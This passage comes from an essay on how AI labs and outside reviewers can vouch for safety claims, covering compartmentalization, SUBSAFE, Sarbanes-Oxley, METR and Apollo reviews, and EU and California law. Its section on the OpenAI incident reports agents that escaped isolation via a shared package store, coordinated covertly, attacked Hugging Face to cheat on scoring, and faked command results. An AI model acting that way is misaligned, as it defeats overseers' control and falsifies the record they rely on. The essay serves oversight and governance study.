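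Three separate authorities share the work. The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, but can choose only among designs that an independent technical authority has accepted. A third authority, for safety and quality, checks that the builders followed the rules. They base their decisions on "objective quality evidence", such as test results and weld inspections that someone else can verify. If the record for a part is missing, the Navy doesn't accept an engineer's assurance that the part is fine.

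Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 without SUBSAFE certification. At the earlier rate, it would have lost about 20 more by now. Better designs, navigation and training must explain some of the improvement, but it would be surprising if SUBSAFE had contributed little.

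The programme's weak point is its evidence. From 1985 to 2017, the director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness results for more than 240 batches of steel, much of it for submarine hulls. Everyone further up could check that the documents existed and met the standard, but the documents were false. The fraud came to light when a metallurgist preparing to take over the job noticed suspicious results. No hull is known to have failed because of it, though the Navy had to spend money checking and monitoring the affected submarines.

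The case gives an AI lab reason to repeat a sample of each team's tests and to have someone else periodically do each sensitive job. The foundry would also have fooled an integrator who read only the teams' reports. An integrator with permission to open the raw test data might have noticed what the new metallurgist noticed.

SUBSAFE also suggests that labs should separate the power to set a standard from the power to set a launch date. A product manager could then choose among safeguards the safety team had accepted but could not lower the standard to meet a deadline.

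### Signatures that rest on other signatures

Large companies have a different way to let one person sign for work that nobody could check alone. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that, based on their knowledge, each quarterly and annual report contains no materially false statement and fairly presents the company's finances. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison.

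No chief executive has examined every invoice, so many companies collect certifications from people lower down, although the law doesn't require this. Each unit's accountant signs for that unit's figures, division heads sign for their divisions, and the two executives sign for the whole company. Each person sees their own unit's books and the statements from the level beneath.

The executives must also certify that they are responsible for controls that bring important information to them, and that they have evaluated how well those controls work. They must tell the auditors about any fraud by managers, however small. An executive at an AI lab could truthfully make a similar claim without understanding the model: "I have set up a way for warnings from every compartment to reach me, and I tested it this quarter." The lab could test this by planting a harmless warning in one compartment and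 seeing whether it reached the executive.

The system's main weakness is that a chain of signatures can give the person at the top a defence as well as a reason for confidence. The early prosecution of managers at HealthSouth, a hospital company, exposed this. Its finance chief had certified false accounts and pleaded guilty in 2003, and all four of his predecessors also admitted taking part in the fraud. Prosecutors charged the chief executive under the new law as well. His lawyers argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005, though a civil court later ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

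Compartments would make that defence stronger. If a lab's own rules barred its chief executive from reading the training recipe, the executive could truthfully say that nobody had told them about a problem with it. A chain of certifications also leaves gaps between units, such as those between a lab's data and safeguards teams. Someone has to sign for each connection, and that person needs to be able to read both sides.

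### Who signs at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides the decision among three bodies. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends which safeguards a powerful model needs before release. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions. The advisory group is the nearest of the three to an integrator, but its members could advise on safeguards without reading the post-training data or the recipe, and they could easily work from summaries.

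In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the standard, a framework that mostly dated from 2023, after it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached the framework's "critical" level of risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for three stages: research, use by staff, and release to the public. A model must pass a review before it moves to the next stage. This is better than a single decision before launch, because a model can do damage while only employees are using it. The company's legal compliance process is narrower, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies it to models released outside the company but only in some cases to models in internal use.

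OpenAI also wants a written argument for safety much earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September, says that labs should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. That doubt is fair, and it means that a signature on one of these documents currently supports a weaker claim than the term "safety case" might suggest.

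The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer the final judgement on whether safeguards were adequate. The company's risk reports then set out its reasoning in public. In August, according to Axios, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. Relying on that condition requires someone inside the company who can confirm that every team is following the safeguards, including teams whose work is secret.

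A signatory would need to know specific training processes in some detail to make the August *Risk Report*'s claim about them from direct knowledge. Labs publish little about who inside them may read what, so an outsider can't tell whether the person who approved such a claim had read the records, heard a briefing, or relied on a team's assurance. Both companies have given some outside reviewers access, but that doesn't show what the companies' own signatories have seen.

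A lab could close much of this gap without revealing secrets. Next to each claim in a risk report, it could state how many people had checked it, whether they worked outside the team responsible, and whether they had read the raw material or only a summary. It could also adopt the weapons laboratories' rule about unaltered letters, so that an integrator's written opinion would go to the board word for word, even if the chief executive disagreed with it.

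### An exception to the strictest rule

An integrator would break RAND's level 5 rule against holding several of the most sensitive compartments, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow access to a "tightly related set". The conflict arguably begins at level 4, where they say no single insider should be able to obtain a complete set of insights. They also write that the strict constraints at level 5 allow no exceptions, even when systems are down.

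Some of the integrator's work fits within the rule. The release officer who compares hashes would need no more clearance than the administrators who passed on Dr. Chen's question at level 5. One reviewer could probably cover the example conversations, human judgements and scoring programs as a "tightly related set", because they all belong to post-training. The ten-reviewer scheme would break the rule because it deliberately pairs loosely related components.

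A better option is to reserve level 5 for tricks that make training cheaper and keep everything that shapes the model's behaviour at level 3. A small team would read all the level 3 material and send written questions about the rest. If Buck is right about which secrets matter least, the team would miss little. But the lab would need another way to check the efficiency code for backdoors, such as having a second person inside the compartment review it.

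A lab that insists on level 5 for everything can't truthfully say that anyone has judged the whole model with knowledge of how it was built. For a model that millions of people will use, that kind of judgment seems too important to give up to reduce the risk of theft, especially when the weapons laboratories haven't given it up. A lab with a read-only team of two or three people should screen and monitor them closely.

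A lab that has never appointed an integrator may still have several people who can see everything, so the choice may also be less stark than the rule implies. Chief executives, heads of research and system administrators often have very broad access, and some of them can change things as well as read them. Before deciding that an integrator is too dangerous, a lab could check its access records to count how many people can already open every compartment. If eight people can, and five of them can also alter the model, appointing two integrators with read-only access would add little to the risk of theft. Removing those five people's power to make changes on their own would improve security more than refusing to have an integrator.

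## What can outside reviewers vouch for?

An integrator's salary, shares and friendships depend on the company whose model they judge, and the chief executive can dismiss an integrator who objects too often. An outside reviewer has less to lose by calling a safety argument weak. Outsiders can also compare companies, which no employee of a single lab could do. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed the risk of misbehaviour by AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

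The drawback is that more people know the lab's secrets. If a lab with three integrators gave a six-person outside team the same access, the risk that someone steals the whole recipe would rise from 5.9% to 16.6%, again assuming that each person has a 2% chance of being corrupt. A reviewer who works with four competing labs is also a more attractive target for a spy than an employee of one of them.

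Reviewers can run some tests without seeing a company's confidential material. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on sealed hardware that kept the weights secret from AVERI and the test questions secret from Google. This method can show how a model answers a set of questions, but to judge a company's whole argument for safety, reviewers have to read confidential material. What they can truthfully sign depends on how much of it the company shows them.

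### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. The first review was *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* and *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* followed in the spring of 2026. "Sabotage" here means harmful actions by the model itself, not tampering by an attacker.

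| Review | What Anthropic argued | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | It agreed |
| March 2026 | Its case on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The report generally presented its evidence clearly, but needed more analysis in places |
| May 2026 | The risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research is very low | The report did not adequately support this |

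Anthropic gave METR unredacted versions of both sabotage reports and non-public material for all three reviews. METR could therefore tell the public whether the deleted passages mattered, which ordinary readers cannot check, and judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion. But much of that evidence came from Anthropic. If a team had misdescribed its own training data, METR could have reasoned correctly and still repeated the mistake, as NASA's reviewers did.

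The May verdict is a criticism of the argument, and METR could hold it while thinking the risk was very low. Anthropic planned changes to the report after the first review, and METR wrote an updated review to cover them but still found the support inadequate. METR (2026) published both reviews and recommends the original, because it assesses the report as METR first received it. This is good practice for the same reason the weapons laboratories' letters must reach the president unaltered. Otherwise, a lab could fix a weak passage after a critical review and leave readers thinking the reviewer had never objected.

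Nobody has to commission such a review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can choose some of the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 *Risk Report* but had not, according to Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR's most recent assessment of Anthropic, from November, covers only how much the company's use of AI speeds up its development of new models. NPR reports in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessment prompted concern about how close the top companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own.

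### Six days at OpenAI

METR got closer to the raw evidence when it investigated an incident at OpenAI. In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, some of which were impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the exercises were scored so they could cheat.

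Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days on OpenAI's premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work for METR, and the third was on contract from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They read messages and transcripts and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

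The report is unusually clear about which facts the investigators checked and which they took from OpenAI.

| Question | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|
| Did the transcripts cover most of the relevant agents? | The investigators traced 100 random messages and estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the activity |
| Had OpenAI removed anything from the transcripts? | OpenAI attested that it had not, and the investigators saw no sign of it |
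| Were any critical steps missing between 26 June and 6 July? | OpenAI attested that there were none; the investigators saw one transcript from before that gap |
| Had the agents falsified their own records? | At least 96 transcripts contained faked command results, all of them small tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones |

On their first two visits, the reviewers worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted the limitations in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by the simpler rule that the agent had used the message board. They learned only on this third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. If they had published after the two days originally planned, they would have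 got this wrong. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the visit, and other labs that set reviewers a short deadline should expect similar mistakes.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, though about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis but acknowledge that they couldn't rule it out. This is another case of Sagan's common-mode error, but using another developer's model to avoid it would have meant letting a competitor's system read OpenAI's unredacted transcripts.

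OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the improvised message boards that its agents had used in training since May, and their later break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training. One researcher told them that agents had learned to collaborate in some circumstances, which might explain why they followed one another's instructions, but checking this was out of scope. OpenAI also redacted some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators could vouch for much of what the agents did, but not for why OpenAI's training had produced a model that would do it.

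In September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI why it provided data for only a limited period, and whether it had refused any request or restricted access to the relevant logs. The answers would help the public judge how far a reviewer's conclusions extend.

METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. The more serious threat to its independence is that it needs labs to invite it back. Wijk and colleagues say they knew their report might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Their candour is reassuring, but a reviewer with a legal right to enter would not have had to consider this.

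### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside reviewers depend on employees who will talk to them. By 1 October 2026, about five weeks after METR published its report, OpenAI had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a report in *The Wall Street Journal* that the three allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

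OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. It did not say publicly what the researchers had shared.

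The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said OpenAI had given him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the researchers also said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI responded with an internal memo as well as its public statement.

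An outsider can't tell who is right without seeing the material. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing assigned work. Either way, a lab that asks staff to brief reviewers should give those staff a written list of what they may share, and name someone who can quickly approve anything else. Staff who have to guess will tend to say too little, and the lab will have a harder time proving that anyone said too much.

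### Terms for the new assessors

On 12 September, before the dismissals, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. Other terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, a non-profit research lab.

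| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with access to selected training data and snapshots |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
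| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assignment comes closest to what a compartmentalized lab needs. It will test, among other claims, the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert control. Apollo can check this against training data and records of how OpenAI intervened during training, which an examiner with only the finished model could not do.

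Apollo is more restricted in what it can publish. It may use information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. There is a reasonable case for this rule, since employees can be mistaken and gossip is poor evidence, but it lets OpenAI decide whether some findings appear. Apollo can at least say when OpenAI has declined to attest to something and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

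Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. It will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee may be able to vouch for more than Transluce can say in public. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

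Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

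Von Arx is right to care about unplanned conversations. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". A list of approved contacts would make a chance discovery like Segrè's at Oak Ridge less likely. OpenAI's worry is also legitimate, because a reviewer who can read Slack can read almost any secret that staff discuss there. The company could reduce that risk by letting assessors search messages on a company machine that logs each search, and take away only notes that a security officer had seen.

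The four differ in how independent they are. Goodfire's work seems closer to a contract than an audit, as Mowshowitz notes, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for over $5 billion. Goodfire may still find faults that nobody else would, but outsiders will give its findings less weight than those of a non-profit that takes no fee.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use. For other faults, the published report should describe the system as the reviewers first found it, as METR's original review of Anthropic did, so that readers can see how well the lab does without help.

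The reviewers have the same problem as the lab, because each of the four organisations sees only one part. A danger that depends on both a training incentive and a gap in OpenAI's tests could escape them all unless they can share their findings. None of them has been assigned to look for tampering by an employee. OpenAI may end up with good evidence about how its models behave, but little outside support for the claim that nobody inserted anything into them.

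### Grading the depth of an audit

Readers learn little from the label "independently assessed" because the assessor may have had anything from a chat window to the training data. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in 2026 by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish these cases. The lowest is an audit of limited duration, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive its auditors.

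Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building assessments around specific claims by the developer, which reviewers then try to verify or disprove. Together with the cases above, this suggests a simple guide to what a reviewer could sign.

| What the reviewer could examine | Example | What the reviewer could truthfully say |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | An ordinary test before release | "On our tests, the model behaved like this" |
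| The lab's argument and private evidence | METR's reviews of Anthropic | "The evidence we saw does, or does not, support the conclusion" |
| Raw records supplied by the lab | METR's visit to OpenAI | "These records show this, and we tested how complete they are" |
| Training data, snapshots and staff, within an agreed scope | Apollo's pilot | "We checked this claim against how the lab trained the model" |
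| Anything, at any time, with the lab treated as a possible deceiver | Proposals for the highest level of assurance | "We looked wherever we chose, and the lab could not have prepared for it" |

In each successive row of the table, the reviewer relies less on the lab's word and learns more of its secrets. A lab doesn't need to give the same depth of access to everything. It could allow deep access to post-training but offer only signed hashes and replay results for its efficiency tricks.

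*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that having reviewers work inside a company can also be more secure than sending material out, because the company keeps control of the machines. It recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. By that standard, six weeks is a start, but the findings of a single visit soon go out of date.

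### What the law requires someone to declare

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. These companies can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees to send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, normally by the time the model goes on sale in Europe. The report must describe the model, document how the company assessed and reduced the model's risks, and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

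Signatories also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with two main exceptions: the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or they searched early and found nobody suitable. In either case, they have to justify the omission in the report. They also promise measures against insiders, such as background checks on people who could reach the unencrypted weights and checks of training data for signs of tampering. The data checks can help test the claim that nobody inserted anything, but the experiments with owls and number sequences showed that such checks can miss a good deal.

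Under the Code, companies give different parts of the organisation responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring risks and for providing assurance. It does not require anyone to understand the whole model. A compartmentalized lab could do all of this while nobody in those roles had read both the training recipe and the post-training data.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet this requirement and its commitments under the EU Code. When these developers release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved, though the act doesn't require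 them to hire any.

SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. It also forbids large developers to misstate how well they follow their frameworks. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The rule doesn't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Compartments make good faith easier to show, because the person who writes a statement may not know that it is false. But it is harder to argue that the statement was reasonable if the company's own rules stopped anyone from checking it.

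The act also protects whistleblowers who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting a substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. That list does not include outside evaluators, so the provision would not obviously protect an employee who took the same information to METR. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns recognises employees' right to report to government agencies, including California's attorney general, and the company runs an anonymous reporting line.

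These protections work less well in a divided lab. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation or a danger, but someone who sees only one compartment may have just a fragment that looks harmless. An engineer who notices odd training data may also have no formal responsibility for safety incidents, and so not be covered by this particular protection.

Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code requires any one person to know the whole model, and neither requires a named executive to certify the facts personally, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires for company accounts. Legislators could close part of this gap without banning compartments by requiring each risk report to name the people who judged the assembled model and list the compartments they could not enter.
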